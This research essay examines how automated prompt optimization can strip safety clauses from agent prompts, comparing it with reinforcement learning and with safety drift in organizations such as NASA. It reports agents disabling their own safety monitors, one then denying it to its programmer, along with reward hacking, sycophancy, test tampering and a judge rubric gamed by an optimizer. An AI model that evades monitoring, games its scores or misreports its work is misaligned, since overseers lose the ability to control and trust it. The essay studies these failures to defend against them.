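OpenAI disclosed two incidents in October 2026 in which agents removed safeguards they could see. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (Kitson, 2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was told not to send messages on the company's chat app and took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

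TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) adds that both agents deliberated about whether to keep the monitoring before they disabled it. OpenAI said the agents were doing routine coding that didn't require disabling it. The company has no satisfying explanation yet and is investigating whether the agents were just too persistent in following instructions or tend to evade monitoring in particular.

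Either explanation is a reason not to rely on the optimizer model's restraint. In the chat-message incident, one instruction outweighed a safeguard that it was probably never meant to affect, much as "Always finish the job in one pass" could outweigh the file agent's duty to ask. But we can't calculate a rate from two incidents without knowing the number of comparable jobs, and neither incident involved a loop that compared prompts by score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions early experiments in which agents deleted their own safety constraints to run faster, but the passage gives no figures.

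Agents have put unauthorized text into their own working instructions, too. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a separate disclosure by OpenAI, which found 27 compaction summaries in one training run with wording like that of a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its restrictions. This shows that added text can weaken restrictions as well as strengthen them, but it is not evidence of how a finished model edits a prompt, because the models were still in reinforcement learning.

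Some designers check proposed edits before scoring them. After the October incidents, OpenAI specifically instructed its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), the optimizer can add clauses to the safety prompt but cannot delete them, and a filter rejects edits with phrases such as "always comply" or "regardless of harm" before scoring. A filter for such phrases would miss an instruction to finish without waiting for input, because nothing in it sounds unsafe.

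### When the executor has to supply the caution

If the safety clause is removed or outweighed, safety depends on how the executor model behaves under the rest of the prompt. The Claude models in the workplace scenarios rarely acted unsafely even without a warning, but text that stresses success can reduce that caution. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) analyzes 437 altered but harmless requests that led Claude 4.5 Haiku to act unsafely while operating a computer. In 34 of them, the wording implied that success or convenience mattered more than leaving the system undisturbed, and the agent treated installing software as authorized. Another 12 defined success as running "without prompts" or "seamlessly", and the agent put reliability ahead of safety.

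These are shares of the failures found, not failure rates, and the requests came from a search for wording that would cause trouble. But a prompt optimizer also searches over wording, and a score based on completed tasks pushes it toward wording that stresses completion. Testers should therefore check how the executor behaves without the clause under the optimized prompt. Testing the original prompt with the clause deleted could make the executor look safer than it will be in use.

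### Shared norms and local rules

The favorable and unfavorable results partly concern different rules. Naam's and Stroganov's models wrote about honesty and care, which developers deliberately instill through documents often called AI constitutions. Lawfare describes these as long statements of a model's values and ethics. They can't cover every local rule, such as a spending limit or a ban on changing files in a certain folder. Compaction increased violations of hard safety norms much less than violations of soft company rules, which is consistent with training protecting the safety norms.

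Local rules often don't state their purpose. An optimizer model can guess why an agent should ask before deleting files, but it can't know why snippets that mention "film" should go to a human reviewer. The optimizer in *SPLICE* deleted or reworded the film rule in most candidates, while GEPA left the credential rules intact. This contrast fits the idea that optimizers are more likely to preserve norms they recognize, but it can't confirm it, because only the film rule lowered the score much.

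*Ouroboros* makes a similar distinction by design. The agent cannot delete or demote five core principles, one of which keeps shutdown and rollback under its operators' control, but it may rewrite its code and prompts after review. Only that review protects a local safety clause in one of those prompts.

### Whether stating the reason would help

A developer could state a safety clause's purpose in the clause itself, as in "Ask the user before deleting any file, because some folders hold the only copy of a document." The reason connects a local rule to a norm that the optimizer model already knows, and it would help the model keep the part that matters when it rewords the clause. Marginal Revolution's *Can AI models consent to their own constitutions?* (2026) quotes the scholar Nick Caputo, who suggests that an AI system may follow its constitution more dependably, and extend it better to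 new situations, if it understands and accepts what the document asks. Caputo offers this as a reason to care about consent, not as an experimental finding.

Including a reason could also make the clause easier to weaken. If the stated danger is losing the only copy, the optimizer model may add an exception for files that have a backup, which is sensible only if the agent can reliably tell which files do. The reason may also be false in the test. Nobody needs the files in the fifty practice jobs, so even a model that understands the clause could conclude that asking serves no purpose there. To prevent this, the developer would have to state that the instructions are for real users and that the test leaves out the harm. The reason also makes the clause longer, so an optimizer that favors short prompts may be more likely to cut it.

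No study appears to have tested whether a stated reason helps a safety clause survive optimization. Summaries have been found to keep constraints more often when they are marked as important, but that finding is about emphasis. OpenAI's agents disabled monitoring after thinking about whether to keep it. A first experiment could be run without an optimization loop. The experimenter could give an optimizer model the same prompt and failed runs with three versions of the clause: one on its own, one with its reason, and one followed by an irrelevant sentence of the same length. It would take about 435 independent proposals for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the deletion rate from 10 to 5 percent at the 5 percent significance level.

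The experimenter would also have to control what the model adds. When Mao and colleagues had a model cut unsafe instructions out of skills, their prompt forbade it to add confirmation steps, approval requirements or backups, so that any improvement would come from the deletion alone. A test of stated reasons could apply the same ban to half the proposals. Without the ban, a model that deletes the duty to ask and adds a backup step might look as safe as one that keeps the duty, at least on jobs where the backup works.

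## Optimization pressure on prompts compared with training on weights

An optimizer can stop the file agent from asking questions by deleting one sentence of its prompt. Reinforcement learning can produce the same behavior without changing the prompt. A training program runs the agent many times on the same tasks and slightly adjusts the model's weights after each batch of runs to make higher-scoring actions more likely. After enough batches, the agent may delete files without asking even though its prompt still tells it to ask. Both methods optimize the same score, but they may differ in how much they can change the agent's behavior, how many trials they need and how easily a developer can find and undo the change.

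### How far one round of selection can go

Suppose the optimizer model writes $n$ independent drafts of a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The usual measure of how much this selection matters is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $q(y)$ is the probability that the model writes draft $y$ and $p(y)$ is the probability that $y$ ends up as the winner. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. If selection changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If it makes a one-in-a-hundred outcome certain, the divergence is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats.

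Choosing the best of $n$ has a simple upper limit. Give each possible draft a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1 according to its score. A random draft is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of $n$ has the density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 1.4 nats for 10 drafts, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Researchers had often treated it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many draws the program makes.

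A few nats of optimization pressure are enough to remove a safety clause if drafts often omit it. If one draft in ten omits the clause and such a draft always wins, the best of 10 lacks the clause 65 percent of the time and the best of 22 lacks it 90 percent of the time. Making the omission certain takes 2.3 nats. Rare omissions are less of a risk in a single round, because choosing among $n$ drafts can make an outcome at most $n$ times as likely. If one draft in 10,000 omits the clause, the best of 100 will omit it at most 1 percent of the time.

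### Why repeated rounds escape the limit

The limit assumes that all the drafts come from the same distribution, but most optimizers write new drafts based on the last winner. *BOND* (2024), which describes a way to train a model to imitate its own best outputs, uses the fact that taking the best of $n$ from a best-of-$n$ distribution is the same as taking the best of $n^2$ from the original. After $M$ rounds, the result is the best of $n^M$. Twenty rounds of five drafts would have a limit of 31 nats, compared with 3.6 for a hundred drafts in one round.

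This equivalence is only a rough guide, because a prompt optimizer carries forward one winning text rather than a whole distribution. Beirami and colleagues prove a result closer to this case, for a program that builds a text in blocks and picks the best of $n$ continuations at each stage. The limit on how far selection can shift the text is the sum of the limits for each stage. If each edit to a prompt counts as a block, twenty rounds of picking the best of five edits can move the sequence of edits by up to 16.2 nats from what the optimizer model would have produced without selection.

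The difference matters most when a prompt has several safeguards. Suppose it has four, each new draft has an independent 1 in 20 chance of omitting each remaining safeguard, and selection always keeps the draft with the fewest. The chance that a single draft omits all four is 1 in 160,000, but repeated rounds can remove them one by one.

| Procedure | Chance that all four safeguards are gone |
|---|---|
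| One round, best of 100 drafts | 0.06% |
| 20 rounds, one draft each, always accepted | 17% |
| 20 rounds, best of five drafts each | 97% |

Some of the loss comes from repeated rewriting alone, as the middle row shows. The measure in nats leaves out that part because it counts only the effect of selection.

Reinforcement learning also builds on its own earlier results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that, without a penalty, divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in nats than best-of-$n$ selection did, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the usual pattern. But the 2022 paper concludes that divergence is an inadequate measure of how much optimization occurred, because the two methods looked more alike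 when compared by how much they had raised the score.

### Small edits with large effects

We can't compare these limits directly with the divergence in reinforcement learning, because the limit for prompts concerns which texts the optimizer model writes, while the divergence in training concerns what the trained model does. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that the best-of-$n$ bound does not apply to the behavior an edited prompt produces, because one line can change behavior substantially and a long addition may change it very little.

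Suppose the file agent asks before 99 percent of deletions with its clause and before 1 percent without it. Deleting the clause changes the agent's behavior by 4.5 nats on every job that requires a deletion. If only one job in 200 requires a deletion, the average over all jobs is 0.02 nats. Developers who use reinforcement learning often penalize the average divergence from the original model, and that penalty would also barely increase if the agent lost this behavior.

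Limiting the changes a method can make does not necessarily make it safer. Wahi calculates an example with five possible outputs and a score that overrates some of them. When the score overrated rare, poor outputs, a restricted method standing in for prompt editing ended with a true reward of 0.60, compared with 0.40 for an unrestricted one. When the score overrated the most common output, the restricted method's true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04. The example illustrates a principle and does not measure how often real systems fail. But drafts that omit a safety clause may be quite common, and if so, an optimizer doesn't have to search far to find one.

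In practice, single edits can have large effects. In the production loops that Wahi ran for document and code review, one edit lowered the pass rate on a test suite from 88.9 to 33.3 percent, and the system reversed it. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced a judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's answers, so it filled in a default rating of 3 out of 5 each time. These ratings happened to be closer to the human ones than the judge's own had been. The average error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimizer selected the placeholder, a mistake that only a human audit caught.

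### Scores reached and trials needed

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement-learning method, using the small open model Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 *rollouts* (scored attempts at a task) on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Starting score | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
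| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA needed 243 to 1,179 rollouts to match GRPO's best validation score, depending on the benchmark. It spent most of its rollouts comparing candidates, and the optimizer model learned from only a small share of them. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this efficiency to the text GEPA reads, such as reasoning and error messages, while GRPO learns from a single number per attempt.

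The comparison doesn't show that prompt search generally exerts more optimization pressure than weight training. GRPO raised the HotpotQA score by only one point and slightly lowered the IFBench score, so a better training setup might have achieved more. GRPO's clear lead in competition mathematics also suggests that some skills are hard to teach through instructions. But prompt search can evidently change an agent substantially without thousands of trials. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, one GEPA run raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on the held-out part of a mathematics benchmark from 85.2 to 90.8 percent after 445 scored attempts, partly by teaching it the expected answer format.

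Reinforcement learning did better in some tests of finding loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems, including 32 based on real regulations with loopholes that authorities had later closed or tried to close. They rewarded a model for good outcomes under the rules without asking it to look for loopholes, and compared four methods with equal numbers of rollouts. The table gives the share of known loopholes each method found.

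| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules | Invented rules in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Best of $n$ | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |

In one simulation of social media engagement, reinforcement learning scored 25 times as high as repeated prompting. But it had no overall lead on the invented rules, so that ratio doesn't show how much stronger training is in general. The three alternatives also searched for individual strategies and did not edit a lasting system prompt, so this is indirect evidence about prompt optimizers. In three of the simulations, Liu and colleagues also penalized divergence from the original model during training, which made little difference to how many loopholes the model found.

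### Three environments with exploitable rewards

Biddulph and Carroll (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. They built three environments in which a model could earn reward by doing the wrong thing, then optimized for that reward with GEPA and with reinforcement learning.

- In *Hinted MMLU*, a model answers multiple-choice questions. Half of them contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the reward favors following it.
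- In *Targeted Sycophancy*, simulated users describe false or speculative beliefs. Records of earlier conversations show that some users trust AI advice uncritically, and the model earns reward for agreeing with them.
- In *Word Chain*, the model links words through common phrases and then criticizes its own chain. Another model grades the result and may reject links whose flaws the first model admits, so false confidence pays.

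In two of the three environments, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to express in words, and that GEPA may search less effectively by making a few large changes than reinforcement learning does by making many small adjustments to the weights. They partly closed the gap by showing GEPA examples of behavior from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so developers can use this method to transfer some of what the model learned into a prompt.

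GEPA's changes to prompts were much easier to read than the changes made by training weights. Optimized prompts that caused frequent reward hacking contained a description of the hack in a significant majority of cases. In all three environments, mentions of the hack appeared less consistently in the written reasoning of models trained to hack at similar rates. One optimized prompt for Targeted Sycophancy included explicit instructions to check a user's history, validate the beliefs of users who relied on "blind trust" and debunk those of skeptics. The trained models' reasoning sometimes included disbelief of a user's claims, but very rarely any mention of treating trusting users differently.

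The setup probably favored prompts. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can hack without writing out any reasoning about it. A trained model may therefore not mention its strategy, whereas a prompt has to contain something that produces the behavior. The trained model's reasoning might be more revealing on a programming task where cheating requires planning.

They then had a language model delete the descriptions of hacking from the optimized prompts. The exploitable reward generally fell, hacking became less frequent, and performance on the intended task improved. Deletion did not always eliminate the hack. In one case, a remaining instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" still led the model to support users' delusions. In another, a remaining description of the model as a "logic engine" working with a grading script made it more likely to copy answers from a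 fake script in the question.

### What a reader can miss

Even a plainly worded prompt may have effects that are hard to predict from reading it. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA with the reward reversed, to search for prompts that made a model fail. The resulting prompt added facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an otherwise ordinary request for an answer in a certain format. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76 to 10 percent, mainly because the model ended most responses with the format's placeholder instead of an answer. A reviewer might have noticed the irrelevant facts but could hardly have predicted this effect.

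A missing clause is harder to notice than a strange addition. Biddulph and Carroll expect a strategy learned by GEPA to appear in the prompt because the executor model needs instructions to carry it out. But the file agent needs no instruction to delete files without asking, and it will probably do so once the clause is gone. A reader who sees only the final prompt will find nothing wrong with it.

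A similar problem came up in an early version of the Word Chain environment, where the executor often skipped the self-criticism even before optimization, which was already the behavior the reward favored. Biddulph and Carroll changed the task to demand criticism more forcefully. They warn that optimized prompts may not reveal hacking that a model does without being told to.

Checks on added text also miss deletions, because a deletion adds no wording to match. Wahi's production loops scan new wording for instructions to read files, browse or run commands. Such a scan caught three bad edits in about fifty iterations.

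To find a missing clause, a reviewer has to compare the prompt with an earlier version or with a separate list of required clauses. Comparing it only with the previous round's version may not be enough, because a clause can weaken through a series of small edits that each look reasonable. Wahi likewise notes that a cap on changes per round does not limit their total, and that a single permitted edit may replace a large block of text.

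Such a comparison is still much easier for prompts than for weights. If reinforcement learning teaches the file agent to ignore its clause, the prompt stays the same, and the developer can't read what changed by comparing the old and new weights. The developer has to test the agent on jobs that require a deletion. Those tests are also necessary after prompt optimization, because new text can outweigh an intact clause.

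### Undoing a change

Developers can return to an earlier version with either method if they keep old prompts or old copies of the weights. The main advantage of prompts is that developers can reverse one edit and keep the rest. If GEPA has added useful advice about sorting photographs but removed the instruction to ask, the developer can restore that instruction without losing the advice. Removing one habit from a trained model usually means training it again, with less certainty about what else will change.

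However, some behavior learned through training depends on the prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning could cheat on arithmetic tasks by tampering with the test. During training, their prompts included the sentence "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly." The models cheated nearly 100 percent of the time with that sentence and almost never without it. In this case, removing a sentence reversed most of the effect of training, but a developer would have to know which sentence to remove.

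Changes to weights can also spread further than changes to prompts. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, training on real regulations made the model better at finding loopholes in invented ones, in the best case by more than 15 points over training on the invented ones directly. A deleted clause affects only agents that load the edited prompt, but prompts are easy to copy and can work well on other models. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score from 53.0 to 62.0. Gains like this would encourage a developer to reuse a prompt, even one that has lost a safety clause.

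Prompt search also requires less access and fewer resources. A developer can run it on a commercial model whose weights they can't change, and can repeat it whenever a deployed agent starts to fail at new tasks. In Agrawal and colleagues' comparison, six GEPA searches of average length use about as many rollouts as one GRPO run. Each search gives the optimizer model new opportunities to drop a safety clause. A developer who reviews a training run carefully but accepts prompt updates automatically may therefore lose more safeguards through the prompt, even if reinforcement learning can change the model more deeply.

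## How production pressure wears down safety rules in organizations

People were dropping rules that slowed their work long before programs edited prompts. Organizations usually measure output every day, while serious accidents are rare. Suppose that skipping a certain check saves a maintenance crew two minutes and causes an accident once in 10,000 times. If the crew skips it 1,000 times a year, it saves about 33 hours and has a 90 percent chance of avoiding an accident that year. The chance of avoiding one for five years is still 61 percent, and by then newer crew members may have learned the job without the check.

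Safety researchers have several explanations for why organizations gradually stop following their safety rules. Most of their evidence comes from studies of accidents, and they disagree about how much production pressure contributes.

### Rasmussen's boundaries

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and unsafe work. People constantly vary how they do a job, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Management's demand for efficiency and workers' preference for less effort push the work away from the first two boundaries and toward the third.

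Backup safeguards can hide the erosion of safety rules. If a plant has several independent protections, breaking one has no visible effect as long as the others hold, so nobody learns from it. How much one worker can safely skip then depends on what people in other departments have already skipped. Rasmussen concludes that such protections are likely to decay over time when pressure to cut costs dominates. Similar redundancy hid the loss of credential safeguards in So and colleagues' experiments.

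Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The accident resulted from decisions about ship design, harbor design, cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and the crew's working patterns. The people making these decisions were each trying to run their own part of the system efficiently, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen argues that if the final mistake had not happened, another would probably have caused the accident later.

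Safety campaigns can move work back from the boundary of safe operation, but according to Rasmussen the effect lasts only as long as the campaign, because the pressure for efficiency never stops. Widening the safety margin may not help either, since people tend to adapt and use up the extra room. Rasmussen prefers to make the boundary visible and let workers practice near it.

The model is conceptual and includes no measurements of how fast work drifts. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation of the model that reproduces the drift in various scenarios. This shows that the model's assumptions lead to the predicted behavior, but not that real organizations meet those assumptions.

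### From O-rings to foam

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known about the seal problems for years. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that they used heat-resistant putty as an additional sealant, and because the shuttle kept returning safely, their repeated fixes seemed to work. NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. When engineers warned about low temperatures before Challenger's last flight, they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

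In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. People accept a departure from a standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure comes to seem normal. The language can change along with the standard. In *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, Geraghty describes how "a no-go below 53°F" turned into "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness". An optimizer that softens a safety clause has a similar effect, because the new wording still expresses concern but no longer forbids anything.

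Vaughan attributes the Challenger launch to more than production pressure. She rejects the usual story that managers worried about schedules and budgets knowingly overrode the engineers. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reproduces a passage in which she recalls that what she had taken for rule violations were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". She also blames the scattering of knowledge across groups that shared too little of it, and a culture in which people explained away unwelcome test results. On this account, safety can decline without anyone deciding to sacrifice it for speed.

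The evidence of schedule pressure is better for Columbia, the shuttle that broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The design requirements prohibited such debris, but NASA had gradually begun treating foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Of the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to check, seven had lost foam from the same part of the tank.

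NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months. Managers tracked the spare days left in the schedule, and headquarters sent out a screen saver that counted down to the date. Staff earned praise for every extra day they found. By December 2002, they were skipping or postponing some tests that had been required.

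That October, another large piece of foam had come off. After earlier known losses from this part of the tank, NASA had opened an "in-flight anomaly", which someone had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers asked only for an analysis, and its deadline slipped until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

Some senior managers told the accident investigators that there had been no undue pressure, but the workforce described a great deal of it. The investigators concluded that the evidence supported the workforce and that the schedule appeared to have influenced the decision to keep flying. The schedule can't explain the whole change, though, because NASA had called foam damage an "accepted risk" as early as 1992, nine years before it planned the 2004 launch.

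NASA justified continuing to fly partly on the grounds that foam had never endangered a shuttle in 112 flights. Only three of those flights had known foam losses from this part of the tank, and only those three are relevant to how dangerous such a loss is. Under the formula behind the rule of three, three safe outcomes are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to a 63 percent chance that a loss endangers the shuttle. Adding the October loss and two that nobody had noticed at the time would have lowered that limit to 39 percent. The 112-flight record was about as informative as a validation set with very few binding cases.

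### Practical drift

On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent almost two years looking for a culprit and didn't find one. *Friendly Fire* (Snook, 2000) attributes the accident to *practical drift*, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each group adjusts its procedures to suit its own daily work. This does little harm while the groups work separately, but when they suddenly have to work together, each may wrongly expect the others to be following the written rules.

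Snook concludes that everyone behaved much as theory would predict. Leveson, Allen and Storey apply a different model to the same event in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. They look for inadequate control over safety at each level of the organization, while Snook starts from the habits of each group. The two explanations are compatible, since practice can drift only if nobody corrects it.

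The same thing could happen to two agents that developers optimize separately. Suppose the file agent stops asking before deletions because a second agent makes a backup every night. The second agent's optimizer then makes it skip large folders to save time. Each change might look reasonable in its own test, but together they could let the file agent delete the only copy of a large folder. Only a test that runs both agents together would reveal the problem.

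### Compliance under pressure, measured

Hospitals provide some of the best data on rule-following because staff need to wash their hands often and a device can record whether they do. Dai, Milkman and colleagues analyzed records of 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals, with more than 13.7 million opportunities for hand hygiene, in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (2015). The caregivers wore radio badges, and units on the soap and sanitizer dispensers tracked when the dispensers were used, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When taking a break could mean life or death*.

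Hand-washing compliance averaged about 43 percent in the first hour of a 12-hour shift and 35 percent in the last. The regression estimate of the decline was 8.7 percentage points, or about one more missed hand-washing for every eleven or twelve opportunities. The decline was steeper when work was more intense, and compliance was higher after longer breaks between shifts.

In Infection Control Today's *Hospital workers wash hands less frequently toward end of shift, study finds*, Dai suggests that tired staff concentrate on their main tasks, such as assessing patients and giving out medication, and treat hand-washing as less important. This resembles the multitask model, in which effort goes to the measured task, but dispenser records can't separate a change in priorities from ordinary fatigue. The decline also differs from drift because hand-washing recovers after a break. The rule hasn't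 changed, and no worse version of it passes to the next shift. An agent that starts each task with a fresh context has no comparable fatigue, but a break won't restore a clause that an optimizer has deleted.

According to WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, a follow-up study examined the electronic monitoring of more than 5,200 individual caregivers in 42 hospitals over more than three years. KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018) reports that the gains faded, and by the third year dispenser use had fallen back to its level in the first month of the program. The researchers calculated that at this pace it would take ten years to lose the whole improvement. Dispenser use slumped in units that stopped monitoring individuals. Measuring compliance therefore helped, but the benefit depended on continued attention from managers.

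Most studies of production pressure use questionnaires instead of sensors. *Behaving safely under pressure* (Bronkhorst, 2015) surveyed more than 6,000 Dutch health workers and found that work pressure was directly associated with their safety behavior. A good *safety climate*, meaning a shared sense that the organization takes safety seriously, partly offset the harmful effects. *Work Intensification and Safety Performance* (Bunner) surveyed 122 Austrian companies with high accident rates and found lower safety compliance where work had intensified. Both results are correlations, and bad management may cause both high pressure and poor compliance.

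Pressure can also lead people to break rules without meaning to. In *Production Pressure, Cognitive Failures, and Injuries Under an Insecure Job Climate*, Lee, Tomas and colleagues (2023) surveyed 176 American workers twice, a month apart. Workers who reported more production pressure also reported more lapses of memory, attention and action, which were associated with more injuries. The sample was small and recruited online, and the study measured the pressure and the lapses at the same time. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier research linking production pressure to lower compliance and more underreporting of accidents. Underreporting makes the problem harder to correct because it makes the workplace look safer than it is.

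Meta-analyses suggest that the effect of job demands on safety depends on the kind of demand. *The effect of challenge and hindrance stressors on safety behavior* (2012) found that demands people experience as obstacles significantly reduced compliance with safety rules, while demands they experience as challenges had a near-zero association with it. Researchers usually count a heavy workload and tight deadlines as challenges, so this is evidence against a simple rule that more pressure means less safety. The other large meta-analysis, *Safety at Work* by Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), combined 203 samples totaling 186,440 people. It found that the most important type of demand varied by industry, while a supportive environment consistently explained the most variance across industries.

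These findings suggest that pressure affects safety most when it conflicts with a rule and the organization gives people little support for following the rule.

### Drift in hindsight, and rules that deserve to go

Investigators who work backward from an accident will nearly always find departures from the rules. Rasmussen writes that in practice people never follow rules and instructions to the letter, so it is easy to find someone who broke one by following established practice. The same departures may be just as common in organizations that have had no accident. To show that drift raises the risk of accidents, researchers would have to compare organizations that have had accidents with those that haven't, or record the changes before they know the outcome. The Challenger, Zeebrugge and Black Hawk cases show in detail how drift can happen, but not how often it leads to disaster.

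Breaking a rule can also be sensible. People who write instructions usually consider one task at a time and can't foresee every local condition, while a worker may be handling several tasks at once. Rasmussen notes that civil servants can strike simply by following the rules. Even in nuclear power plants, operators' violations often seem rational given their workload and the time available.

Some rules should be relaxed or replaced. Rasmussen argues that operating close to a well-understood boundary may be safer than requiring an excessive margin that will erode unpredictably under pressure. He also describes how American regulation shifted from detailed prescriptions, which typically took six to ten years to write, toward general duties that let companies choose the method. This shift resembles the run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 deleted its working instructions and kept only its values,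 except that a regulator can still enforce the general duty.

The file agent's clause could also be too strict. If the agent has to ask before deleting a temporary file it created a minute earlier, an exception would save time and probably do no harm. But an exception for everything in the working folder might look just as reasonable in the prompt and earn about as many points. A developer has to know what real users keep in that folder to judge whether the broader exception is also harmless.

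### Where agents resemble organizations and where they differ

NASA counted spare days in the schedule, and the file agent's loop counts finished folders. Neither number falls when a safeguard disappears. Small departures from safety rules can also add up unnoticed, because current practice becomes the standard for judging the next change. NASA compared foam damage with damage on earlier flights, and an optimizer compares each candidate prompt with the previous winner.

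The agent's feedback can be even poorer than an organization's. An organization that takes too many risks will eventually have an accident, and people may then restore the rule. The agent's practice files have no owners, so the loop can run forever without any signal that a deletion matters, unless the agent's failures with real users become new test cases.

Human workers usually have more reasons than an AI agent to resist production pressure. A ferry crew can drown with its passengers, and a nurse who neglects hygiene can catch an infection or lose a license. An agent has no comparable stake, and it has nothing beyond its training, such as colleagues or a professional body, to uphold its standards. But this difference is easy to exaggerate, since hand-hygiene compliance was below 50 percent despite professional norms and personal risk, and some models behaved safely in tests even without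 a safety clause.

The loop also runs much faster in prompt optimization. The shuttle flew 113 missions in almost 22 years, with formal reviews between flights. A prompt optimizer can run dozens of rounds without anyone reading the intermediate results, and a developer can copy the final prompt to thousands of agents at once. A bad habit spreads more slowly in an organization, so a new manager or an outside inspector has more time to notice it.

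A developer using a prompt optimizer can save every candidate, score and edit, and find the round in which a safety clause disappeared. The Columbia investigators, by contrast, had to search old photographs and film to discover two of the foam losses. Snook's kind of drift leaves no such trace, because the written procedure stays the same while people stop following it. The closest equivalent in an agent is a clause that stays intact while newer text has more influence on the agent's behavior.

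Several writers have applied these ideas to AI, mainly to the people and companies that use it. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes an essay by Johann Rehberger about companies that treat the output of language models as if it were reliable. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger worries that they confuse the absence of a successful attack with security. This growing trust is different from an optimizer deleting a clause, but it can make such a deletion more dangerous. A developer who has approved many harmless edits may stop reading them and miss one that removes a safeguard.

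Others extend the idea to the agents themselves. CIO's *Agentic AI systems don't fail suddenly* (2026) describes agents whose behavior changes gradually as developers refine prompts, add tools and update models. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker uses "drift into failure" to describe a series of locally reasonable decisions that leads to disaster. In *Conditions, Not Causes*, atadjacentpossible applies this idea to agents and acknowledges that doing so is an inference. Neither source gives evidence that selecting prompts by task score removes safety clauses.

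The history of organizations can't supply that evidence either. It shows that safeguards can erode among competent people who mean no harm, and it suggests things to test, such as whether redundant safeguards decay faster than single ones, or whether agents optimized separately fail when they have to work together. But we can't use an 8.7-point decline over a hospital shift to estimate how many rounds a clause will survive. For that, researchers need experiments on the loops themselves. They can rerun the file agent's loop from the same starting prompt with a different score, whereas accident investigators can't rerun the months before Columbia's last flight without the 2004 deadline.

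## Putting safety into the optimization objective

If a score doesn't measure obedience to a safety clause, the obvious remedy is to add that measure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, only the attributes that the proxy leaves out have to fall to their minimum, so if the developer also scores obedience, the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect the clause to disappear. For the file agent, the developer would count how often the agent asks before a deletion as well as how many folders it finishes, and the difficult part is deciding how to combine the two numbers.

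### The price of a violation

A weighted sum adds them:

$$R(H) = S(H) + \lambda\,G(H)$$

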